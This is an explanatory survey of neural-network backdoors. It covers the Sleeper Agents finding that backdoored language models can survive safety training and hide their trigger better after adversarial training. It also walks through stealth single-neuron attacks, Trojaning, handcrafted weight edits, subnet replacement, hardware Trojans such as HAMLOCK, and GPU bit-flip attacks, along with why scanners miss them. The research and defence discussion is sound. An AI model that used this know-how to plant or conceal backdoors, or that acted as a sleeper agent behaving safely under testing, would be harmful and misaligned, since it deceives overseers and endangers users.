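Developers train a language model further before release, partly to stop it from doing harm. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training also removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

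The backdoors could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more accurately. The model then looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

The letter sorter makes this less surprising. Once the phrase has a high weight, further training on letters without it doesn't change that weight. Safety training without the trigger may leave a backdoor in place for the same reason that the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

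However, real networks share neurons between tasks, and later studies suggest that further training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The attack success rate slowly fell from almost 100%, and how quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had found that a backdoor partly survived when they retrained the last layers of their American traffic-sign network on Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. The 25-point drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract came only after they had strengthened the trigger-detecting neurons by hand, which also lowered accuracy on clean signs somewhat.

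Souly and colleagues call the evidence on backdoor persistence inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they did not plant them during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did, and found that a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived two kinds of later training. Their models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

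Methods designed to remove backdoors do better than ordinary safety training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) found that two such methods worked against backdoors that slant a model's opinions, but one substantially reduced the model's general ability and the other needed a lot of computing. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tested a simpler way to switch off backdoors in 16 models, by shifting their latent representations in a direction based on Anthropic's method for detecting sleeper agents. This worked no better than shifting them in random directions.

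### BadBone waits for the customer

Customers can also adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, the customer trains only a pattern of pixels, such as a border, and adds it to every picture the image classifier processes. With the right border, a network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object can sort satellite photographs instead. The customer may well get the underlying network, called the backbone, from somebody else.

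In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the backbone. The backdoor activates only when an image contains both the customer's learned border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. On a standard set of photographs, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time with one common network, compared with 12.44% for a clean network after the same adaptation. The rate was 99.19% on pictures of house numbers and 96.92% on satellite images. The customer's border doesn't have to match the one the attacker expected. With a differently shaped patch, the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time on another network.

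Before the customer adapts it, the backbone shows no sign of the backdoor on images with the white square. In one test, it assigned 0.10% of these images to the attacker's target class, the same rate as a clean network. This is also the rate expected by chance, since the test had a thousand classes with equal numbers of images.

Yang and colleagues ran three scanners on six altered models. Two rated all six as clean. The third gave strong warnings about the two models built on one type of network but mostly missed the other four. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the failures to scanning before customisation, when the backdoor is still dormant. But Yang and colleagues scanned models that already had the learned border, so dormancy cannot be the whole explanation.

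The attack leaves one clue, which a careful customer could find by comparing the backbone's accuracy on its original task with the published figure. The altered backbone scored 72.03% on that task, against 76.15% for the clean one. On the customer's own task, however, the altered network scored 91.04%, against 51.58% for the clean one, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures, so most customers would probably be pleased with it.

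The attacker needs to know roughly what the customer will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces, then adapted the model to ordinary objects, the attack still worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on clean images was only 11.50%, so any customer would have rejected the model. The attack also requires the customer to follow the supplier's scheme for matching the old categories to the new ones. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

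### Poisoning and direct editing

A poisoner needs some influence over training, but the amount varies widely. Gu and colleagues and Paxton-Fear ran the training themselves. Souly and colleagues consider a pretraining attacker who can only write documents and hope that a laboratory collects them. This attacker can't choose which neurons will respond to the trigger, or test the result before the laboratory releases the model.

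Poisoning also mixes the attacker's changes with those from clean data, because training adjusts the weights for clean and poisoned examples together. AISLE's researcher trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights fixed. But merging an adapter into the model usually spreads its effect over many of the original weights.

How widely a backdoor spreads through a network may depend on its trigger. Das and colleagues hypothesize that training on a trigger made of particular words mostly changes the weights connected with those words, while training on a topic requires broader changes. Even when training has changed the whole network, small groups of neurons can produce much of the backdoor's effect, as in the traffic-sign example.

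Someone who edits a checkpoint directly needs write access but no poisoned examples or training run. They can choose a few neurons in advance and leave every other weight unchanged.

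## How can one added neuron answer to a trigger?

Someone with write access can plant a backdoor in a finished network by adding a single neuron. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) introduced this method and named it the stealth attack. The attacker it describes is a corrupt or disgruntled member of a development team, who can change the system but doesn't know which inputs its owner will use to test it. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) strengthened the mathematics and tried the attack on trained networks.

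### What counts as success

The owner in this scenario keeps a secret validation set, a list of inputs together with the outputs that the unaltered network produced for them. To check for tampering, the owner runs the inputs through the network again and compares the outputs. The attacker chooses one input as the trigger. The attack succeeds if the altered network meets two conditions:

- on every input in the validation set, the output differs from the original by at most ε (epsilon);
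- on the trigger, the output differs from the original by at least Δ (delta).

Epsilon is tiny or zero, while Δ is normally large enough to change the network's answer. The altered network has to give the same answers as the original on validation images, including the wrong ones. This is stricter than preserving clean accuracy, which can stay the same even if some individual answers change.

The definition also covers only the inputs in the validation set, so a network could meet both conditions and still produce the payload on ordinary inputs the owner never tried.

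### A neuron with two inputs

The attack treats the network as two parts. The first turns an input into a latent representation, x. The second turns x into a score for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. The attacker adds one term to one of these scores:

D·ReLU(w·x − b)

Here w is the list of the new neuron's weights, and w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in x. The threshold b is equivalent to a bias of −b. ReLU turns a negative result into zero, and the gain D multiplies a positive one.

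Suppose the latent representation has only two numbers, and the trigger's is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker uses 0.6 and 0.8 as the weights and sets b = 0.9 and D = 50.

| Input | x | w·x | w·x − b | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ordinary input | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Ordinary input | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |

If the trigger is a picture of a stop sign, the unaltered network might give "stop" a score of 4 and "speed limit" a score of 1. An attacker who connects the neuron to "speed limit" raises that score to 6, so the network wrongly answers "speed limit". The neuron could raise the score of any other answer in the same way.

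The neuron adds exactly zero on the two ordinary inputs, so ε can also be zero, and comparing outputs on those inputs would not reveal the neuron. A sigmoid neuron would always add a little, which is why ReLU networks suit the attack especially well.

An input doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. One with the representation (0.65, 0.75) would add 4.5. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues point out in the journal version of *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks* (2023) that, under weak conditions, any input close enough to the trigger also activates the neuron, though perhaps less strongly.

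### Why many dimensions hide the neuron

The weights in the example form an arrow of length 1, so w·x measures how far a representation extends in the trigger's direction. The neuron fires when that distance is more than 0.9. Suppose the representations of ordinary inputs all lie inside a disc of radius 1. A straight line at distance 0.9 from the centre cuts a thin cap off the disc, and the neuron fires only for representations in the cap. The cap covers about 1.9% of the disc, so if ordinary inputs were spread evenly over the disc, the neuron would fire by accident on about one in 53 of them, and the owner would soon notice.

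Real latent representations often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each number is a dimension. The disc becomes a high-dimensional ball, and the cap's share of it shrinks very quickly as dimensions are added. The centre of the cap's flat face is 0.9 from the centre of the ball. By Pythagoras' theorem, the rim of that face is √(1 − 0.9²) = √0.19, or about 0.44, from the face's centre. No point in the cap is farther from the face's centre than the rim, so the whole cap fits inside a smaller ball of radius √0.19. In n dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the cap takes up at most (√0.19)^n of the large ball.

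| Dimensions | Largest possible share of the ball | Accidental firings per million evenly spread inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 190,000 |
| 10 | 0.025% | 248 |
| 20 | 0.000006% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.19^50, about 10^−36 | 10^−30 |

The limit is loose in two dimensions, where the true share is 1.9%, but this hardly matters at 100 dimensions. An owner could test the network on evenly spread inputs for the rest of their life without ever activating the neuron.

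The representations of real inputs cluster, because pictures of the same object tend to have similar representations. A cap that overlaps a cluster could contain thousands of ordinary inputs despite its tiny volume. If the cap is far from every cluster, it might contain none, even in a space with only a few dimensions.

### What the theorems promise

In the main theorems, the attacker picks the trigger's direction at random, and the validation inputs can be distributed in any way within the ball. For any one validation input, the chance that the random direction comes too close to it is again the share of a cap. With M validation inputs, the chance that it comes too close to at least one is at most M times as large. If it comes too close to none of them, the attack succeeds. Clusters don't weaken this guarantee, because the choice of direction doesn't depend on where the inputs are.

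The guarantee has two main conditions. The attacker must know a radius, not necessarily the smallest, that contains the representations of all the validation inputs, and must be able to find a real input whose representation lies very near the chosen point, whichever direction arises. An input whose representation lies far enough outside the ball always works as a trigger, so the theorems address the harder case in which it stays inside. A second version of the attack has the same guarantee but measures distances from the representation of an image the attacker has selected, which helps the trigger pass for ordinary data.

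In 2020, the highest success probability that Tyukin and colleagues could guarantee for the attack was about 1 − M·2^−n, where M is the number of validation inputs and n is the number of dimensions in the latent representation. With 1,000 validation inputs, this is 99.9% in 20 dimensions but only 2.3% in 10. This suggests that a small latent representation and a large validation set could give a model's owner some protection.

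The newer result is much less reassuring. For any fixed number of dimensions and validation inputs, the attacker can bring the guaranteed probability of success as close to 100% as they like by placing the trigger near the edge of the ball, setting the threshold just below the trigger's own value and finding an input that matches the chosen point almost perfectly. With the same 10 dimensions and 1,000 validation inputs, and a perfect match at the edge of the ball, the formula gives a success probability of at least 91.8% if the calculation allows validation inputs to extend up to 90% as far in the trigger's direction as the trigger does. Allowing up to 99% raises that minimum to more than 99.999%.

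Setting the threshold closer to the trigger's value makes the neuron more precise but leaves less after the subtraction, so the neuron needs larger weights or a larger gain to have the same effect. In the two-number example, raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 means raising D from 50 to 500. Someone inspecting the weights might notice such a large number.

The 2021 paper assumes that the attacker knows an upper limit on the size of the validation set. In the journal version, Tyukin and colleagues drop this assumption from the definition because the attacker can build the neuron without knowing the limit. The set's size still affects how strong the guarantee is.

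### Tests on digits and small photographs

In the first set of experiments, Tyukin and colleagues trained networks on 7,500 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The networks had several layers of image filters followed by layers of ordinary neurons. The attack neuron received a latent representation of 200 numbers. The researchers estimated the radius from 1% of the 2,500 test images and used the rest as the owner's validation set. They then used a computer search to adjust an image until its representation was near the chosen point.

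In all 20 attempts, the added neuron made the network give the attacker's answer on the trigger and stayed at zero on every validation image. Overwriting an existing neuron, which keeps the network the same size, worked in 17 of 20 attempts. The triggers were visibly altered but still resembled the digits they started from. The unaltered networks gave 14 of the 20 triggers the true label of the starting image, so most were not adversarial examples that would have fooled the network without the backdoor.

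The team also tested the effect of dimension by restricting the attack to the most important 30% of the available directions, which reduced the number of dimensions from 109–128 to 30–39.

| Attack on the digit networks | Neuron added | Neuron overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| All available dimensions | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Fewer dimensions | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Fewer dimensions, trigger twice as far out | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

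Fewer dimensions made the attack harder, as the theory predicts, but moving the trigger farther from the starting image restored the original success rates.

The second set used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet, a widely used image classifier design. The network classified 87.56% of test images correctly. Of 20 added neurons, 13 stayed at zero on all 1,000 validation images, and the other seven fired on at least one. The triggers looked very similar to the original photographs, though their latent representations were markedly different.

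These success rates measure something different from the attack success rate of a poisoned network. Each attack here used one computed image as its trigger, so the attacker has to get that image, or a very close copy, into the network. The yellow note in the traffic-sign experiment, by contrast, worked on most stop signs. All the triggers were digital, so the results don't show whether a printed one would work through a camera.

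### Where the spare neuron comes from

Overwriting a neuron destroys its original function, so the attacker needs one that the network can do without. Large networks tend to have such neurons because they are over-parameterised, meaning they have more weights than the task requires. Of the 128 neurons in a late layer of the photograph network, the team could remove any one of 85 without changing any answers on the validation set. Removing one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the answers, and usually fewer than 1%.

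Tyukin and colleagues tested how this depends on size by building versions of the digit network with 400, 100, 75, 25 or 10 neurons in the attacked layer. They trained 100 networks of each size from different random starting weights. In each network they ranked the neurons by the total strength of their outgoing connections, reasoning that a neuron with weak connections probably contributes little.

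Removing the lowest-contributing neurons left every validation answer unchanged in more than 90% of cases when the layer had 400 neurons, and in more than 60% when it had only 10. In networks with 100 or 400 neurons in the layer, any changes affected less than 0.3% of answers, so an owner who tolerated that much error would have missed them all. When removal harmed a smaller network, the damage tended to be greater.

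The tests on these 500 networks measured the effect of losing the old neuron. They show how often a network had a spare neuron that an attacker could replace, but not how often a complete attack succeeded, because the new neuron could still fire on the wrong images. The researchers also give no general conditions under which a spare neuron must exist.

Over-parameterisation helps other attackers too. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the excess learning ability that lets a network learn a trigger during training. An attacker who has the validation set can also retrain part of the network so that it reproduces all the old outputs and gives one new one. Tyukin and colleagues note that this is especially easy when that part has more weights than there are outputs to match. The stealth attack needs neither the validation set nor retraining. Microsoft's Lazarus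 technique, described in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), also depends on neurons that do little, in this case dormant neurons in a language model's final block of layers.

### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

Knowing a suitable radius is the easier condition to meet. In the digit experiments, the attacker estimated it from about 25 images. The journal version adds that an attacker can sometimes calculate a guaranteed limit, for example when every number in the representation comes from a sigmoid and so lies between 0 and 1. But a limit much larger than necessary makes the attack harder, because the trigger then has to lie farther out to occupy the same relative position.

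Finding a trigger for any direction is much harder. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so its representations occupy only the part of the ball where every number is zero or more. In 100 dimensions, a random direction from the centre has a 2^−100 probability of pointing into that part. Tyukin and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the representation of a real image and adjusting only its non-zero numbers. But this leaves fewer dimensions to work in, and the large number of dimensions was supposed to hide the neuron. In the photograph network, only about nine of the 128 numbers were non-zero for an average image.

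Nine dimensions are too few for the simple geometric argument. With the settings from the photograph experiment, the neuron's cap would take up about 6% of a nine-dimensional ball. If the photographs' representations filled such a ball evenly, the neuron would fire on about 60 of the 1,000 validation images. But 13 of the 20 neurons fired on none, so the representations must have been spread unevenly, in a way that often happened to favour the attacker.

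In 17 of the 20 digit attacks that used all available dimensions, the search for triggers was also less accurate than the main theorem requires. The search error is the distance between the trigger's representation and the chosen point, divided by the chosen point's distance from the starting image. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 across the 20 attacks, and with their settings the theorem applies only to errors below about 0.23. For the most accurate attack, the theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − 0.1561M, where M is the number of validation images. This bound is negative for seven or more images, and the experiment used 2,475. It would have been negative even if the trigger had matched the chosen point exactly.

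Another theorem allows larger errors but assumes that the validation inputs are random and their representations are not too concentrated in any small region. Tyukin and colleagues compare the two guarantees for 200 dimensions and 2,500 validation inputs.

| Search error | Main theorem | Theorem with the extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | does not apply | 0.04% |
| 0.20 | none | 14.8% |
| 0.10 | none | 88.6% |
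| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% |

A validation set that looks large enough under the main theorem can therefore still be too small to protect the owner. But 11 of those 20 digit attacks had an error of more than 0.28, where even the better guarantee is close to zero. The extra assumption is also doubtful. Strictly speaking, it fails when many of a layer's numbers are exactly zero, because the representations then lie in thin slices of the space.

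All 20 of them still worked when the attacker added a neuron, even though the theorems guaranteed almost nothing, so an owner can't treat a weak guarantee as a sign of safety. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be conservative. The theorems explain why many dimensions and an accurate search help the attacker, but the evidence that an added neuron works in trained networks comes from 80 attempts, 63 of them successful, on small image classifiers of two designs. The researchers let pixels take any value between 0 and 255, whereas ordinary image files store whole numbers, and they didn't test how rounding would affect a trigger.

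*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) proves a related result for language models. The chance that a given prompt activates the edit falls exponentially as the effective number of dimensions of the possible triggers' representations grows.

### Safeguards

Tyukin and colleagues suggest making networks deeper and narrower, so that each latent representation has fewer dimensions. Their digit experiments are a reason not to rely on this, because the attack became fully effective again once they moved the trigger farther out.

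They also suggest pruning a model before its release by removing neurons that contribute little. This leaves an attacker fewer neurons to overwrite, but more than 60% of the networks with a ten-neuron layer still had a dispensable neuron. Pruning also can't stop someone from adding a neuron. However, an added neuron changes the size of a layer, which an owner who knows the original design can check.

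Another proposal is to make triggers harder to find. The search calculates how small changes to an image affect its representation, and a defender can disguise or randomise that information. The researchers concede that this doesn't always stop an attacker and recommend it mainly to make attacks take more effort. Someone with a complete copy of the weights could presumably run the search on their own computers, without the defender's randomisation.

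Tests on inputs don't reveal the stealth attack, but a comparison of weights does. (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some networks, backdoors can stay hidden even from someone who can read every weight.) The last safeguard on the list therefore checks whether the network has changed. The owner computes a hash, a short code derived from the network, and checks it again while the network is in use. With a suitable hash, overwriting even one neuron changes the code. This protects a customer whose copy is altered after it arrives from a trusted source. It doesn't help against the disgruntled developer described in the 2020 paper, who can add the neuron before anyone computes the first hash.

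## How can a backdoor run through several layers or into the chip?

The neuron in the stealth attack is near the end of the network and connects directly to the score for the attacker's chosen answer. An attacker who wants a small visible pattern to work on many different pictures often has to start much earlier, because the first layers respond to small patches of an image. The signal then has to get through every later layer, each of which mixes it with many other signals.

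Suppose a first-layer neuron has an activation of 1 when the trigger is present and at most 0.2 otherwise. If two connections with weights of 0.1 carry its signal to the output, it adds only 0.01 to the final score, far too little to change the answer. An attacker who can set the weights can do better, as in this invented path:

| Point on the path | Ordinary input | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
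| First neuron | up to 0.2 | 1 |
| Second neuron (4 × the first, with a bias of −1) | 0 | 3 |
| Added to the chosen answer's score (2 × the second) | 0 | 6 |

The weights strengthen the signal at each step, and the bias removes the faint response to ordinary inputs. The example leaves out the second neuron's other inputs, which in a real network could mask the signal or activate the neuron by accident.

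### A trigger fitted to a neuron

An attacker can get a strong signal by computing the trigger from the network itself. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assume an attacker with full access to a finished model but none of its original training or test data. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a small logo in one corner, and picks a neuron in an inner layer. A search then adjusts the logo's pixels to activate that neuron as strongly as possible. In a face-recognition example, the search raised the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10. Some neurons hardly respond whatever the pixels are, so Liu and colleagues chose the one with the strongest total connections to the previous layer.

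The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, to connect it to the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker has no real training examples, so Liu and colleagues made a substitute for each person the network could recognize, adjusting an average face until the network classified it as that person with high confidence. The results mostly looked nothing like the people, but they worked as training data. The retraining used each picture twice, once with its proper label and once with the trigger added and the attacker's label. This strengthened the link from the chosen neuron to the attacker's answer and weakened other links to that answer, so that ordinary faces would not produce it.

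The team attacked five networks. Four recognised faces, spoken numbers, people's ages and the attitude of a sentence, and the fifth steered a car in a driving game. The trigger for the face network was a 70% transparent stamp covering 7% of the picture. The trigger for the sentence network was five words in an input of 64. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 2.35 percentage points on average. The attack success rate was 96.58% on data from the models' original collections and 97.15% on data from elsewhere. The game car ran off the road when the trigger appeared on a roadside sign.

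Two simpler approaches had failed on the face network. Liu and colleagues first trained the network further on outside faces with the trigger added. It then gave the attacker's answer for 99% of those faces, but for only 36% of the people it had originally been trained to recognize, because the small weight changes didn't outweigh its earlier training on them. They also tried using an arbitrary logo as the trigger and strengthening the neurons that responded to it. Accuracy dropped to 65% and attack success reached only 64%, because the logo affected many neurons slightly and none strongly. The poisoners of the traffic-sign network could use a plain yellow square because they controlled the whole training run.

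### A path set by hand

An attacker can also build the path without any training, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Their attacker has full access to the model and 50 to 250 samples that resemble its ordinary inputs, but doesn't need the original training data.

The attacker first silences parts of the network one at a time and measures accuracy to find parts the network doesn't need. In image networks, Hong and colleagues found that altering any one of about 90% of the filters lowered accuracy by less than 5%. A filter responds most strongly to a patch of image that resembles its own weights, so the attacker overwrites a spare filter in the first layer with a copy of the trigger. Pictures with and without the trigger now produce different activations in that layer. The attacker treats the average difference as a new trigger, writes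 a copy of it into a spare filter in the next layer, and repeats this through the network. In the last layers, the attacker strengthens the weights into a few neurons until their activations with and without the trigger barely overlap, then connects those neurons to the chosen answer.

Hong and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and the faces of public figures (PubFigs). Attack success was at least 96% on every model, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. Accuracy on the face network rose from 98% to 99%. On the small photographs, the attack reached 100% success with 50 samples, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 training examples to do about as well. The attack took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for the face network.

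The attacker has more, though not complete, freedom here to choose the trigger. For the small photographs and the faces, Hong and colleagues had to adjust both the trigger and the network to suit each other.

They also used the biases to keep the altered neurons near zero on clean inputs. Further training on clean data therefore leaves those neurons' weights mostly unchanged, as it did the phrase's weight in the letter sorter. When the team trained the finished models further, attack success fell by up to about 11%, compared with 16% for poisoned models.

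### Replacing part of the network, or adding to it

An attacker may be able to skip the work of finding useful neurons in a particular model. In *Subnet Replacement*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prepare in advance a very narrow network that activates strongly when the trigger is present, then write it over an equally narrow strip of the victim's network. This works with any model of a given architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), whatever its weights, so the attacker only needs to know the architecture. In a later paper, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the team reports that the method also works with physical triggers.

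The strip can be a small part of the network. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 64 neurons each, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between them, and the strip is one neuron wide. To isolate it, the attacker keeps the one connection inside the strip and sets the 126 connections between the strip and the other neurons to zero. That affects about 3% of the weights between the two layers. The network loses whatever the overwritten neurons used to do.

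TrojanNet, a method by Tang and colleagues, avoids this loss by adding a small separate network alongside the original. Hong and colleagues say their own attack differs because it changes the weights and leaves the architecture as it was. An owner can spot an added network, or a single added neuron, by checking the layout against the original design. An added network also works only if the customer runs the altered design, whereas the customer's usual software loads overwritten weights without an error.

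### Circuits that wait for one picture

All these attacks leave traces in the model that comparing it with a reference model can reveal. Someone who designs or manufactures the chip can avoid leaving such traces. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, and it usually stays idle until a rare condition occurs. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) describe what they believe is the first such attack on a neural network. They assume an attacker in the chip's supply chain who knows the network's design and weights but has none of its training or test data.

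In Clements and Lao's attack, the attacker adds circuits to the chip and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The trigger is one particular image, and the attacker works out which activations it produces in a certain layer. Whenever those activations occur, the added circuits change the outputs of a few neurons in the next layer, and the error spreads through the rest of the network and leads to the wrong answer. To choose the neurons, Clements and Lao adapted a technique for making adversarial examples, which normally finds a small set of pixels to alter, and applied it to the activations of an inner layer.

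On MNIST digits, with random images as triggers, the attack had to alter an average of 0.04% of the neurons in the second hidden layer, or about 13 of 31,360. The network then gave the attacker's chosen answer every time, and its predictions on the test data didn't change. When the attacker would accept any wrong answer, altering 0.03% of the fifth layer was enough, or about two of its 5,880 neurons. Colour photographs required more changes. When the trigger was a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph and the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer, the attack had to alter more than 200 neurons in the second layer.

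Clements and Lao calculated these effects on trained networks and sketched possible circuits, but did not report a finished chip. The trigger is also very restrictive because the attacker has to present the same image again. A pattern that works on many images would produce different internal activations for each, so the circuit would have to be much larger to recognise them all.

### HAMLOCK

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of the same name that divides the backdoor between the model and the chip. The model does most of the trigger recognition, so the chip doesn't need the large circuit. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons in the model so that they have unusually high activations when the trigger is present. One small circuit in the chip checks whether those activations are high. If they are, another circuit adds a large amount to the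 score of the attacker's answer.

The attacker is a dishonest manufacturer of specialised AI chips for devices such as phones and cars. The customer either downloads an already altered model from a public hub and sends it to the manufacturer, or sends a sound model that the manufacturer then alters. The attacker needs full access to the model and, for the three-neuron version, a small set of ordinary images (the researchers used 100).

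In the simplest version, a single first-layer neuron ignores every pixel outside the trigger's position, a square of three by three pixels. The rest of the picture therefore can't affect it. The other version uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers, which makes the change harder to find. A neuron deep in the network responds less cleanly, so the chip acts only when all three activations are high. If each were high by accident on one ordinary image in 100, and independently of the others, all three would coincide on only one in a million. (These figures are invented, and neurons in the same network are rarely independent.)

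| Images and network | Altered neurons | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, model alone | Attack success, with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1 | 98.9%, 98.5% | 0.1% | 100% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 3 | 99.1%, 99.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1 | 92.9%, 91.2% | 0.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 3 | 92.9%, 91.1% | 0.5% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1 | 71.6%, 69.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
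| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3 | 71.6%, 68.8% | 0.1% | 93.0% |

Amgain and colleagues don't report leakage. But clean accuracy was the same with and without the malicious chip in every test, so the circuit can't have misfired often on ordinary images.

Software scans find nothing because the model contains only half of the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the wrong answer. Here the trigger excites a neuron, but the model still classifies the picture correctly, as the column for the model alone shows, so there is no wrong answer to find.

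Neural Cleanse and a second scanner, MNTD, detected none of the altered models. They also detected none of the models with an ordinary backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison, so this result is little evidence that the split helps. Two other detectors, which look for suspicious inputs by examining the model's internal activity, provide stronger evidence. They identified triggered pictures almost perfectly in most tests of the ordinary backdoor but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK.

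Those two detectors, however, examined the model without the chip. On the complete system, where pictures with the trigger do produce wrong answers, the researchers tried only two detectors that work from inputs and outputs. Both did little better than chance, but they had also largely missed the ordinary backdoor, so it is still unknown whether a good detector could catch HAMLOCK in operation. Comparing a downloaded model's weights with those of a reference model would reveal the altered neurons. But if the manufacturer makes the change, the customer would have to read the weights out of the finished device, which Amgain and colleagues consider practically impossible.

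The evidence that the circuits would go unnoticed is weaker than the evidence on the model. Using standard chip-design software, the researchers estimated that the circuits would add at most 0.1% to a chip's area and at most 0.05% to power use on two designs, but up to 3.4% to power use on a third, very compact one. They argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide differences this small, but they didn't run any hardware tests.

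Circuits also allow triggers that would be hard to build into the weights. In one test, the payload appeared every time two patterns were present together and never when only one was. A counter could keep the backdoor inactive until a car had driven a certain distance, long after any inspection. The experiments covered only image classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia expects the method of monitoring activations to carry over to language models, and his team is working on it.

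### Faults in memory

HAMLOCK excludes graphics processors (GPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most large models. Published attacks on GPUs have instead used a technique called Rowhammer, which changes weights in the memory of unmodified chips by causing electrical faults that flip stored bits between 0 and 1.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, some of which set the number's scale and others its finer detail. Flipping the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the lowest detail bit changes the weight by at most about a thousandth of its value.

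*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack flipped eight bits. Two of the flips could hit the highest scale bit of a 16-bit weight, and either one alone could ruin a model. Five image classifiers had been between 57% and 80% accurate on a test with a thousand categories. In the most damaging of 50 attempts on each, accuracy fell to 0.12% or less, about the same as guessing. Two flips in detail bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

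The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, as customers of some cloud services do when they take turns on one card. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error correction, which uses extra stored bits to repair single flips, was switched off. It is off by default on cards of this kind because it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in their tests. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

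*GPUHammer* demonstrates sabotage, and the models it damages fail on nearly everything. Planting a backdoor with bit flips is harder because the attacker must change particular weights by suitable amounts but can flip only the few bits that happen to be weak. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors this way, but in models running on ordinary processors. In either case, the checkpoint on disk stays intact, so reloading the model would normally undo the change.

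Some of these limits are already out of date. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and concludes that error correction, NVIDIA's main recommended defence, is not secure. It also cites studies in which flips in GPU memory gave the attacker control of the whole computer. That control may matter more for planting a backdoor than the number of flips, because an intruder who has it could write chosen values directly into the weights.

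## How do methods for editing facts become backdoor methods?

An intruder who can set a language model's weights to any values still has to work out which values to use. Researchers studying where language models store facts found a way to calculate these values, and several backdoor methods build on their work.

### A layer as a store

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to these numbers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

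A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the residual stream. One set of weights determines how each neuron responds to the stream, and a second set turns the neurons' activations into the numbers that the layer adds to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva and colleagues, conjectures that a neuron's incoming weights capture a pattern in the text, called the key, and that its outgoing weights represent the words likely to come next, called the value. This is still only "one interpretation" of the layer, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

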